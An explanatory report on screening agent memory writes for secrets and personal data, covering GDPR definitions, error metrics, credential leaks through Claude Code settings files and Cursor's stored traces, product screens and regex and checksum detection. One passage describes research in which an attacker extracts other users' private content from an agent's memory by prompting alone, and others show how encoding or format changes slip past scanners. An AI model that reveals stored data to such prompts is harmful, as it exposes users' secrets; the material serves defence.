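# Screening what AI agents write to long-term memory for secrets and personal data

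## What is agent memory, and what should be kept out of it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. Many agents also have memory, which is information that an agent stores in one session and can read in a later one, such as notes, facts about the user and summaries of earlier sessions. Memory spares users from repeating themselves and lets an agent resume a project that takes weeks. The agent also stores whatever passed through the conversation, which can include passwords, access keys and details of people's health, money or families.

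A write-time screen checks each item just before the agent saves it to memory, and can let the item through, change it or refuse it. Even without a screen, the model itself offers some protection. According to *Memory tool*, Anthropic's documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, Claude "usually refuses" to write sensitive information to memory files. Developers who want a stronger guarantee should add their own validation to remove such data before it is written.

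### From conversation to stored record

A language model can use only the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length and holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) treats the window as short-term memory and divides long-term memory as psychologists do for people, into semantic memory (facts), episodic memory (particular past events) and procedural memory (how to do a task). *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in a window, however large, automatically carries over to the next session, so anything the agent needs later must be written to long-term memory.

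*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes writing and reading memory as three operations. M is the current memory, and φ is the new material from the agent's work, such as tool outputs, plans and feedback.

- Formation selects and rewrites candidates for storage: M′ = F(M, φ).
- Evolution merges the candidates with older records, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless: M″ = E(M′).
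- Retrieval, R(M″, o, Q), takes the agent's current observation o and its task Q and returns the records that bear on them, which then enter the context window.

In the simplest systems F only appends raw observations to a log. In others a second model condenses them first.

Suppose a developer, Marta, asks a coding agent to repair the tests of an invoicing program. She pastes in `postgresql://billing:k7Vq2xLm9T@db.example.com:5432/invoices` and adds that she needs the tests working by noon on Thursday because she has an appointment at the diabetes clinic after lunch. The pasted line is a connection string containing a username (`billing`), a password (`k7Vq2xLm9T`), a server and a database name, and anyone who can reach the server can log in with it. Both the string and the appointment are now in the context window, and the agent has a use for both. What remains of them next week depends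 on the kind of memory.

*Notes in files.* With Anthropic's memory tool, the model issues a command such as `create`, with a file path and the text to store, and the developer's program carries it out. Marta's agent might create `/memories/invoicing.md` with the words "To run tests: export DB_URL=postgresql://billing:k7Vq2xLm9T@… then make test. Due Thu noon, Marta at diabetes clinic after." Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the model to assume its context might vanish at any moment and to record its progress, which encourages it to write more. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works similarly. *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session begins with an empty context window and that the agent's own notes carry over what it has learned. Anthropic lists build commands among the typical contents of those notes, and a command is a likely place for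 a connection string.

*Extracted facts.* Other systems use a model to extract short statements from the conversation. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used ones: Mem0, which extracts important information about the user across sessions, and Memobase, which keeps a structured profile of each user alongside dated events. An extractor can produce sensitive text that the conversation did not contain. From Marta's message, it could produce "Marta has diabetes," although she never said so and may be taking her son. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

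A vector store keeps each statement with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A later question about when Marta is free can therefore retrieve the clinic record, even though they have almost no words in common. A graph store keeps entities and the relations between them. For example, it can link "Marta" to "diabetes clinic" through the relation "attends".

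*Session summaries.* An agent can record information that the user never asked it to remember. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, turns past threads into local memory files in the background, and according to OpenAI's *Memories* it redacts secrets from the fields it generates. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes how ChatGPT's newer memory system, Dreaming, synthesises past conversations without waiting for a request. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources.

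Each of these forms holds readable text, which a screen can inspect. Hu and colleagues also count as memory what a system stores in model weights or in a model's internal numerical states. In MemT-1.0, an example given by Lin and colleagues, every update alters a matrix of numbers. A search for text patterns won't find a password in those numbers, so in such systems the text must be checked before it is converted.

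### Secrets and personal data

A secret is a value that grants access, either by itself or with a partner value such as a username. Common examples are passwords, API keys (codes by which one program identifies itself to another), tokens and private keys. Marta's connection string is dangerous because anyone who reads it can use it immediately, without knowing anything about her. An administrator can make every copy useless by changing the password, but someone first has to notice that the old one leaked. An agent rarely has a good reason to remember the value itself. A note such as "The connection string is in the environment variable DB_URL" is just as useful in the next session, and it stays true after the password changes.

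A record of Marta's clinic appointment can harm her even though nobody can log in with it. The harm depends on who reads it (an employer, an insurer, a colleague with access to the same project notes), and she cannot replace her medical history. Yet she may want the agent to remember the appointment. Anthropic's consumer products let the user decide whether to store such details. By default Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a setting that turns them on, so that Claude can take a gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes. Claude does not store government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status, whatever the setting. OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT* describes the model as trained not to remember health details proactively unless the user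 explicitly asks. A screen for personal data therefore has to apply someone's preferences as well as recognise the data.

The usual legal definition of personal data comes from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 4 defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them, directly or indirectly, by a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier, or by factors specific to their physical, physiological, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology.

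Many detection tools call their target PII, for personally identifiable information, and look for a list of types such as names and phone numbers. The legal definition of personal data is broader. "The developer who leaves early on Thursday for the diabetes clinic" is personal data if a colleague could work out who that is. Replacing a person's name with a code does not change this while somebody holds the key that links the two. The GDPR calls this replacement pseudonymisation if the key is kept separately and protected, and recital 26 still counts the result as information on an identifiable person.

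Within personal data, Article 9 of the European Union's regulation singles out special categories:

- data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical convictions, or membership of a trade union
- genetic data, and biometric data that serve to identify a person uniquely
- data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation

The article prohibits processing them unless one of ten exceptions applies. The first is the person's explicit consent for specified purposes. Marta's appointment very probably counts as health data, because Recital 35 includes any information on a disease or on past, current or future health, whatever its source. "Doctor's appointment on Thursday" alone is a less clear case, since it reveals almost nothing about her condition.

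Consent has to come from the person the data describe. Anthropic advertises that Claude will already know who a user's manager is and how that manager likes updates written. If the notes also mentioned the manager's surgery, the user's choice of settings would not count as the manager's consent. The GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, but it does not exempt the companies that provide them with the means of processing.

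The legal categories do not match everyday ideas of what is sensitive. Article 9 mentions neither passwords nor bank details. Chen and colleagues, whose software ranks text on a four-level sensitivity scale, write that the special categories include financial accounts, location and minors' data, but Article 9 lists none of these. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used a model to label stored ChatGPT memories, with one label for personal data, another for special categories, and others for information that OpenAI treats as especially sensitive, such as passwords, financial account information and government ID numbers.

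The EU is negotiating its definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, that data need not count as personal merely because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

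### Counting a screen's errors

Suppose an agent tries to write 1,000 items to memory, and 20 of them contain something sensitive. The base rate, or share of items that are sensitive, is 2%. A screen flags 25 items, of which 16 are sensitive and 9 are harmless. The 9 harmless items are false positives, or false alarms. The 4 sensitive items that the screen let through are false negatives, or misses.

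| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | What share of the flagged items is sensitive? | 16 / 25 | 64% |
| Recall | What share of the sensitive items did the screen flag? | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 71% |

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, would be 98.7%, but a screen that never flags anything would score only slightly lower, at 98%.

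These figures count items, but evaluators can also compute all three measures per span, where a span is the exact stretch of sensitive text. Marta's note has at least two sensitive spans, the password and the clinic. A screen that finds only the password flags the item correctly but misses the clinic. Suppose the 20 sensitive items contain 30 sensitive spans, and the screen marks 27 spans, 18 of them correctly. Span precision is 18/27, or 67%, and span recall is 18/30, or 60%, down from 80% per item. Span scores also depend on how strictly evaluators match boundaries. If the screen marks `k7Vq2x` and leaves `Lm9T`, an evaluator who requires exact matches counts one false positive and one false negative, while one who accepts any overlap counts a success.

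Whether to count items or spans depends on what the system does after it detects something. If it refuses to store a flagged item, the item count is the relevant one, because a single detected span keeps the whole note out of memory. If it removes or replaces only the marked text, the span count is the relevant one, because any unmarked text is still stored.

### What each error costs

A secret that screening misses can stay in an agent's memory for a long time. Lin and colleagues observe that an agent can recall a maliciously planted entry across an indefinite number of future sessions, and the same is true of a password saved by accident. They add that sensitive content can accumulate indefinitely if a system has neither automatic expiry nor a way for users to delete records. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes at the start of every session. At five sessions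 a working day, a password on line 12 enters the context window about a hundred times a month, whether or not the task needs it. Each time, the model might copy it into an answer, a tool call or a new note. Somebody might also extract it from the store. Evolution, the merging step, can also copy the password into other records, where it remains after the original note is deleted.

When the screen raises a false alarm, the agent loses information it needed. The identifier of a code change is a long string of letters and digits that can look much like a key. If the screen refuses the note "change 9f3c2ab… broke the tax calculation", the next session may spend an hour finding that out again, and nobody will connect the lost hour with the screen. Lin and colleagues list such losses among the security problems of memory, since aggressive filtering reduces the availability of legitimate records.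 Chen and colleagues make the related complaint that masking every private value removes cues the agent needs to form and find memories.

Some losses from screening don't count as errors. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how Wadsworth Kaplan, a user, asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Keeping those results out of memory would have counted as a true positive, because they are health data, but the user would have lost the advice. Precision and recall would miss this loss because they don't measure whether the screening policy itself is right.

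Another limit of F1 is that it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. It can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Equal weighting is hard to defend for a live database password, because a leak may lead to the loss of the database, while a forgotten note wastes only an hour. For a gluten allergy that the user has asked the agent to remember, refusing to store it may well do more harm than storing it.

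## How does sensitive content reach stored agent data, and where can it be stopped?

Coding agents and the software around them have left credentials in settings files, session logs and project instructions, and at least one attacker has used such credentials to break into a company's systems. Little of this data is agent memory in the strict sense, but it comes from the same kinds of conversations and commands that a memory system draws on. The cases therefore show how credentials get into storage and how long they can stay there.

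### Approved commands in Claude Code

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a shell command. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again," it adds a rule to a file in the project folder, `.claude/settings.local.json`, and skips the question next time. The rule is sometimes a general pattern, but according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), it is often the full command. For example, if Marta's agent proposes `PGPASSWORD=k7Vq2xLm9T psql -h db.example.com` to look at the invoicing database and she picks that answer, Claude Code may save her password in the file.

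Here the program surrounding the model copies a command into a file, so the model's own caution does not help. Anthropic's assurance that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory files applies only to text the model composes. Apiiro, a security company that investigated these files in November 2026, found the same behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents it compared, only Claude Code wrote full approved commands to a project file by default.

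Apiiro searched for the file on GitHub, a website where developers publish code in repositories, which store a project's files and the history of their changes. The fullest press account, IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), reports 104,185 public copies, of which 1,122 contained 1,379 secrets in all. Older versions of the file held another 734 that no longer appeared in the current copies. Counting those in a second settings file, which teams share on purpose, and in transcripts of agent sessions, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

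Other reports give different numbers for the same search. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, gives the total of 2,539 secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, which adds up to only 2,282. Since 1,160 is exactly the difference between 2,539 and 1,379, InfoQ seems to have mistaken the number of files for the number of secrets.

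Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it matched the format of a known provider's keys (636 of the 1,379) or appeared with the address of a publicly reachable server (743). Database passwords were the largest group, at 379. Apiiro did not try to log in with any of the secrets, so some may no longer work, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key still did. Apiiro also sells security products, which gives it a reason to count generously.

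*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that about 1.1% of the files where Claude Code stores approved commands contained a secret. The rate rose sharply with file size, from fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes to one in ten files over 8 kilobytes. These files grow each time the user approves another command. A notes file that an agent extends after every session grows in much the same way, so the chance that it contains a secret probably rises with use too.

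Claude Code is supposed to keep the settings file off GitHub. When it creates the file inside a repository, it adds the name to a list of files for Git to ignore. That list is stored in the developer's own Git configuration, not in the project, so it doesn't protect the file when someone continues the work on another machine. The list also has no effect on files that Git already tracks.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the leaks appeared when "the files were manually created and checked in". Apiiro traced 1,105 affected repositories and found that 539 had a commit (a saved set of changes) that modified the file and listed Claude as co-author. Both accounts can be true, because after a person has checked in the file, Claude Code appends each new approval to it, and the agent's next commit can publish the addition.

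Ordinary secret scanners caught only part of this. Apiiro ran two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643. Both missed 215 files, so together they flagged 907, or 81%, against 57% for TruffleHog alone. (TechSpot describes the 215 as secrets, but IT Post and Cornelißen both describe them as files, which fits the other counts.) These percentages measure recall against Apiiro's own judgement of which files contained secrets. The test can't measure precision, because Apiiro ran the scanners only on files in which it had already found a secret.

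Apiiro attributes the misses to the form of the text. Scanners recognise providers' key formats well, but a password after `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p` looks like an ordinary word in a command. Agent notes often contain such commands, as Marta's note on how to run the tests does.

*Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, from another security company, Lakera, describes a scanner the company built after Kirill Efimov noticed the same file inside packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the scanner found the file in 428 of about 46,500 packages, and that 33 of the files contained live credentials. That is one file in 13, compared with one in 93 in Apiiro's search. The samples differ, the definitions probably do too, and neither rate applies directly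 to agent memory.

A user reported the behaviour to Anthropic in August 2025. According to TechSpot, that report and later ones closed automatically after 60 days without activity. After Apiiro's publication, Cherny said Claude Code had not removed secrets from these files so far. He said the team was considering a basic secret scan but gave no date for it.

### Session logs at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its November 2026 account, *An update on our recent security incident*, describes an attack that began with stored agent traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's sessions. Cursor kept some of these traces in storage it shared with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the access key, and an attacker used it to copy the traces.

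A small number of the traces contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found archived source code, customer support data, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials that customers had sent to the support team. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on a server from which Cursor's users download extensions. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

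Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the exposed traces. This figure counts customers, so it does not measure the recall of whatever redaction Cursor had applied. The damage depends only loosely on the number of missed credentials, since a few were enough for the attacker to reach other systems that held more. The age of the data also mattered, because most of the traces dated from 2025 and Cursor had kept them for offline analysis long after the sessions ended.

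Traces count as memory only if the agent reads them back. But memory systems extract their facts and summaries from this kind of raw material, and many keep it afterward.

### Instruction files and questions to the agent

The closest documented case to agent memory itself involves the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `GEMINI.md` for Google's Gemini CLI. *The New .env*, from the security company Radware, examines such files for credentials and says that they increasingly hold live keys alongside the conventions and context they are meant to hold. A note on fixing an "API key invalid" error turned up repeatedly, and it gave the cause as a placeholder where the key should be. The natural way to complete such a note is to paste in a working key, and the note is the sort of lesson an agent would record for its next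 session.

Like an agent's own notes, the contents of such a file enter the context window every session, where an attacker may be able to reach them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, a paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL 2025, shows that an attacker who can only send prompts to an agent can get it to reveal private content from its stored interactions with other users. Keeping that content out of memory would have prevented the leak, but restricting access to the files or database would not, because the agent itself has legitimate access to them.

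### From the raw log to the backup

In a system with all the usual parts, Marta's message goes first into a raw event log, then into extracted statements, a consolidated record, a search index and eventually a backup. An agent that writes its own notes to files skips some of these steps. A screen can be placed before any of these steps, and its position affects what it can find.

Secrets are easiest to stop before they reach the log. Cornelißen advises developers to refer to passwords through environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to a program. Marta's command would then contain `$DB_URL`, and any log, approval rule or note that copied the command would include only that name. He also recommends approving families of commands, with a rule such as `Bash(npm run:*)`, so that Claude Code has no specific command to save. Neither measure helps if the program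 prints the password in an error message, or if a user pastes it into the chat as Marta did. They don't protect personal data either, because the agent has to read about the appointment to plan around it.

#### Raw event log

A screen on the raw log has the most evidence because it receives the connection string as Marta pasted it, and the rest of the string helps identify `k7Vq2xLm9T` as a password. Anything the screen removes is also missing from every later form of the data.

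A screen that inspects only messages can miss text that reaches the log by another route. Braintrust, whose software records agent sessions for developers, found that one of its packages had saved API keys in the metadata attached to traces. Neither the user nor the model had written these keys in a message, so such a screen would have missed them. Braintrust's *Claude Agent SDK API keys recorded in trace metadata* explains that the package did not capture keys supplied through environment variables. It tells affected developers to upgrade and then replace every key the package may have recorded.

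Error reports can have the same problem. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes a blog, describes a case in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. When a request to a model failed, Hermes saved the whole request for diagnosis, including the header with the access token. Its export function left out a list of files known to hold credentials, such as session transcripts and the file of environment variables, but the error reports were not on the list and were exported. Foma found seven of these reports on its own installation, each with a live token. This is a weak source describing a single installation, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

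Since November 12, Hermes has masked the token before writing such a report, but reports already on disk are unchanged. Foma contrasts this with Claude Code, which redacts known key patterns when a user uploads a transcript as feedback but leaves the log on the user's disk in plain text. A developer who reads that a product "redacts secrets" therefore needs to know which copies are redacted.

Redacting the log can make failures harder to diagnose, because developers use it to reconstruct what went wrong. If Marta's tests had failed because of a typing error in the password, a redacted log would hide the cause. This is one reason to keep the original log for a short time under stricter access and to screen what goes from it into memory. The Cursor case shows the risk of keeping originals, since they can be kept longer than needed or end up with another company.

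#### Extraction by a model

When a model turns the conversation into short statements, a screen can inspect the model's input or its output, and the results can differ considerably. From Marta's message, the model might produce "The password of the billing account is k7Vq2xLm9T". This keeps the password but drops the connection string around it, so a pattern that looks for connection strings no longer matches. Detection would be easier on the input, where the connection string is still whole. Screening there would also keep the password from the extracting model, which matters if another company runs that model.

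Personal data can present the opposite difficulty, because an agent can infer a statement such as "Marta has diabetes" that appears nowhere in the input. An input screen could remove the mention of the clinic that led to the inference, but then the agent would also lose the reason Marta is away on Thursday. To catch the inferred statement itself, the screen has to read the output.

The extractor can also filter out sensitive content if its prompt includes instructions to omit passwords or health details. This adds little processing, because the model already reads the whole conversation. However, the same model then both writes the text and judges what is sensitive, and the record doesn't show when it judged wrongly. A separate check on the output can at least catch a password that the extractor copied against its instructions.

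#### Consolidated record

Merging memory entries can create sensitive content out of harmless parts. Suppose that memory already holds "Marta is the only developer on the invoicing project", and that other sessions add "The invoicing developer is away on Thursday afternoon" and "Thursday's absence is for a visit to the diabetes clinic". A screen that looks for a name next to a medical term could pass all three, because the statement that mentions the clinic names nobody. The merged record, "Marta, who develops the invoicing program, goes to the diabetes clinic on Thursday", contains both, and only a screen that checks the merged record can flag it.

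Secrets can come together in the same way. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create files and insert text into existing ones. If `/memories/invoicing.md` already has a line that reads "DB password:", the agent can insert `k7Vq2xLm9T` below it. A screen that inspects only the inserted text gets ten unlabeled characters that could be almost anything. Inspecting the whole file as it would read after the change also gives the screen the label, but this takes more computing, and old text in the file can trigger an alarm about an unrelated change.

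A screen that runs only on new writes misses sensitive content stored before someone turned the screen on, or before the vendor added a pattern that matches it. Those records stay as they are unless someone scans the existing data or the system happens to rewrite them during a merge.

#### Index

Text has to be screened before the system computes its embedding, the list of numbers used in the search index. If the system embeds "Marta is at the diabetes clinic on Thursday" and only then removes "diabetes" from the text, the embedding still reflects the original sentence. A search for diabetes can still retrieve the record, and the match itself hints at the removed word. A pattern search cannot find the word in the embedding, but a model trained for the purpose can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. Anyone who later corrects a record therefore has to recompute its embedding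 too.

Many vector stores also keep a copy of the text next to its embedding so they can return it quickly. These systems then hold at least two readable copies of each statement, and deleting the record may not delete the copy in the index.

#### Backups and other copies

Apiiro's search gives a good idea of what happens in backups, because a Git repository, like a backup, keeps earlier versions of files. Apiiro found 734 secrets only in old versions, where anyone who looked could still find them. It also counted 211 forks, which are separate copies made by other users, with the same secrets as the 74 original repositories. Half of the settings files with secrets had been in their repositories for more than 217 days.

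By this stage a scan can find secrets but can no longer prevent their storage. Cursor responded to its incident by adding secret scanning to all its code repositories and extending it to other internal data, which can shorten the time a secret stays there. The company also asked the services that had issued the leaked credentials to revoke them, since nobody could retrieve the attacker's copies. An appointment like Marta's can't be revoked, so if it has reached a backup, someone has to find and delete the record in every copy.

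A system that stores both secrets and personal data therefore has reason to screen twice. It is better to screen for secrets before logging or extraction, while the text is unchanged. Screening for personal data works better after extraction and merging, when the inferences and combinations exist, but before the system computes the embedding.

### Screens in four products

Several products already offer a check somewhere along this path. They differ in what they look for and what they do when they find it.

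NVIDIA's NemoClaw, software for running agents in a restricted environment, checks an agent's calls to write to paths that hold memory, comparing the content with 14 patterns for secrets. If one matches, NemoClaw refuses the write and returns an error. The agent can then try again without the matching text and still save the rest of the note. A check on write calls alone would not cover changes that an agent makes to a file through shell commands.

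Hindsight, a memory system for agents, checks content against a larger set of 44 patterns, and the operator can choose whether it redacts the match or blocks the content. The check is off by default, and switching it on later does not remove sensitive content already stored, because Hindsight does not rescan old memories. The paid version adds a check by a model, which could in principle recognise sensitive text that has no fixed format.

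AgentCore, the agent platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), stores conversations as raw events and derives long-term records from them. By default, it filters personal data out of the long-term records but leaves the raw events unchanged. Marta's appointment is therefore still in the event store and any copies of that store, though a developer who knows only about the filter could easily believe the system doesn't hold it. A filter for personal data may also miss secrets such as database passwords, because they don't identify anyone.

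Fluree, which makes graph database software, redacts the sensitive content it detects and issues a warning. The warning explains why part of the text is missing. It is also useful when the redacted text is a password, because a password that reaches a memory write has already passed through the context window and perhaps the log, so its owner may want to change it.

| Product | Where the check sits | Detector | Action and default | Known gaps |
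| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA NemoClaw | On write calls to memory paths | 14 secret patterns | Refuses the write and returns an error to the agent | Does not look for personal data; depends on the agent using a write call |
| Hindsight | On new memories | 44 patterns; the paid version adds a model | Redacts or blocks, as the operator chooses; off by default | Does not rescan old memories |
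| AWS AgentCore | Between raw events and long-term records | Filter for personal data | Keeps personal data out of long-term records; on by default | Raw events keep the original text |
| Fluree | On new memories | Automatic check of the content | Redacts and warns | Stores any sensitive text that the check did not mark |

The three systems would handle Marta's note, which contains a connection string and mentions the clinic, differently. NemoClaw would block it if one of the 14 patterns covers database connection strings. If the agent then removed the password, the note would pass with the clinic still in it, because the patterns are for secrets. Hindsight would store the whole note unless someone had turned on the check. AgentCore might leave the mention of the clinic out of the long-term record, depending on whether its filter treats an appointment as personal data, but it would keep the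 full message among the raw events.

None of the four vendors appears to publish precision or recall for its screen. NVIDIA and Hindsight give the number of their patterns, but that number doesn't measure quality. A set of 44 patterns has higher recall than a set of 14 only if the additional ones match secrets that agents try to store. In the settings files that Apiiro examined, 743 of the 1,379 secrets counted as real because of the server address beside them, and adding more providers' key formats would do little to catch such passwords.

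## How do pattern matching and entropy tests find secrets?

Most secret scanners begin with regular expressions, or regexes, which are formal descriptions of text patterns that a program can search for. Most of the patterns in Hindsight's *Memory Defense*, for example, are regexes that each match a single company's keys. A scanner usually collects every string that matches one of its patterns, then discards those that fail a further test, such as a checksum or a minimum entropy. The later tests can only remove candidates, so a secret that no pattern matches goes undetected, no matter how random it looks.

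### A pattern for AWS key IDs

Programs that use Amazon's cloud services identify themselves with an access key ID, which the regex `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}` describes in three parts:

- `AKIA` matches those four letters and nothing else.
- `[0-9A-Z]` is a character class, which matches any one digit or capital letter.
- `{16}` repeats the class exactly 16 times, which makes 20 characters in all.

The pattern matches `AKIAIMW6ASF43DFX57X9`, but it would not match if one of the last 16 characters were a hyphen or a lowercase letter. It also misses IDs that begin with ASIA, the prefix AWS uses for temporary keys, so those need their own pattern.

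The fixed prefix makes accidental matches very rare. In a long random text in Base64, an encoding that writes any data with 64 characters, the chance that a match starts at a given position is (1/64)⁴ × (36/64)¹⁶, or about one in 170 billion. For this reason, when Meli, McNiece and Reaves searched public GitHub files for *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), they chose 19 types of key with distinctive formats. They left out passwords, which can be almost any string.

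As written, the regex also matches inside a longer string, such as a 30-character product code that happens to contain AKIA. Meli and colleagues therefore put `(?<![\w])` before each pattern and `(?![\w])` after it, so that no letter, digit or underscore (`\w`) can stand directly before or after the match. Some search programs don't support such conditions, including an older version of Gitleaks, according to its documentation. A rule in Debian's *gitleaks.toml* instead uses `\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word, and for this pattern the effect is the same. Both versions miss the key in `prod_AKIAIMW6ASF43DFX57X9`, because the underscore counts as part of the word.

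The character class is wider than it needs to be. Sivakumaran's *A bitwise analysis of AWS access key identifiers* reports that key IDs use base32, whose standard alphabet has only the capital letters and the digits 2 to 7. The example above, which Meli and colleagues present as likely to be valid, ends in a 9, so it can't be a real ID. They may have invented or altered it for publication. `AKIA[A-Z2-7]{16}` would be more exact, but accidental matches are already so rare that it would help little.

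A key ID isn't dangerous alone. Sivakumaran compares the ID to a username and its secret access key to a password. The secret access key has no distinctive format, so scanners look for it near the ID. Meli and colleagues looked for a partner value within five lines of each key that needs one. In the files they collected from GitHub's live search, they found a partner for at least 80% of these keys of each type.

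Hindsight has a pattern for the key ID but none for the secret access key. If an agent writes both into a note, the redact setting masks the ID but stores the secret access key, which is more sensitive, while the block setting keeps both out.

### Specific and generic patterns

Companies can make their keys easy to find. GitHub's older access tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), the same format as the identifier of a code change. In *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats*, GitHub explains that it added prefixes such as `ghp_` for a personal access token and `ghs_` for a token that one server uses with another. Base64 text does not contain underscores, so random Base64 text can't produce these prefixes.

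A specific pattern stops working when the company that issues the token changes its format. GitHub (2026) announced that new `ghs_` tokens for apps would grow from 40 characters to about 520. The prefix is followed by the app's number, an underscore and a JSON Web Token, which is a signed record in three parts separated by dots. GitHub warned developers that `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` may not match the new tokens, since the character class doesn't include underscores or dots. Hindsight's documentation still describes this type as `ghs_` followed by 36 characters, although Hindsight's separate pattern for JSON Web Tokens might catch the signed part.

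Encoding a secret also hides its prefix. In Base64, text that starts with `AKIA` becomes text that starts with `QUtJQ`, which the AWS pattern doesn't match. GitHub (2025) added detection of Base64-encoded GitHub tokens to its scanner. A more general solution is to decode anything that looks encoded and scan the result.

Many secrets have no prefix, so scanners look for them with generic patterns that rely on the words around a value. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, examined samples of nine scanners' errors and traced many to such patterns. A scanner called Whispers uses `.*[A-Za-z0-9_]+(key|token)$`, which matches any text ending in "key" or "token". It flags placeholders such as `testkey` and `sampletoken` but misses `api_key="xxxx"`, where the word comes before the value. A similar pattern for passwords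 flags `pwd`, a common command that prints the name of the current folder.

A keyword-proximity rule combines a loose pattern for the value with a word that must appear nearby. Keys for the sports service Strava, for example, are 40 lowercase letters and digits, so one rule accepts such a string only if "strava" appears within 40 characters of it. These rules work less well when the keyword is common. TruffleHog looked for GitLab tokens of 20 to 22 characters near the word "gitlab", and it reported `add-a-file-using-the-`, part of the address of a GitLab help page, as a token.

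A generic rule from a Gitleaks test configuration, Debian's *generic.toml*, shows how such a rule handles a password like Marta's. It requires, in this order:

1. a keyword such as "key", "token", "secret" or "password"
2. up to 20 further letters, digits, spaces or similar characters
3. an assignment sign such as `=`, `:` or `=>`
4. a value of 10 to 150 characters, which the rule captures
5. a quotation mark, a space, a semicolon or the end of the text

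`PGPASSWORD=k7Vq2xLm9T psql` meets all five conditions. The extracted statement "The password of the billing account is k7Vq2xLm9T" does not, because "is" is not an assignment sign. `postgresql://billing:k7Vq2xLm9T@db.example.com` contains none of the keywords. A specific pattern for connection strings works better there because it can find the password by its position between the colon and the `@`.

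### Checksums

Some numbers contain a built-in check against typing errors, which a scanner can use to discard strings that merely have the right shape. The best known is the Luhn check on payment card numbers:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add everything up. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of ten.

Payment companies publish 5555 5555 5555 4444 as a number for testing, and it passes:

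```
Card number:    5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   4 4 4 4
After doubling: 1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   8 4 8 4
Sum:            12      + 12      + 12      + 24      = 60
```

If the last digit were a 5, the sum would be 61 and the number would fail. For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit gives a multiple of ten, so about one in ten random digit strings passes. If an agent's notes contain 1,000 order numbers of 16 digits, a pattern that matches any 16 digits flags all of them, and adding the Luhn check reduces the false alarms to about 100.

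Hindsight describes its card pattern as 13 to 19 digits with regular separators and mentions no checksum. Computers often record the time as a number of milliseconds, which currently has 13 digits. If the pattern also accepts digits without separators, it would flag every such timestamp. The Luhn checksum would remove nine in ten of these false matches. Checking the first digit would also help, because Visa numbers begin with 4 and current timestamps with 1.

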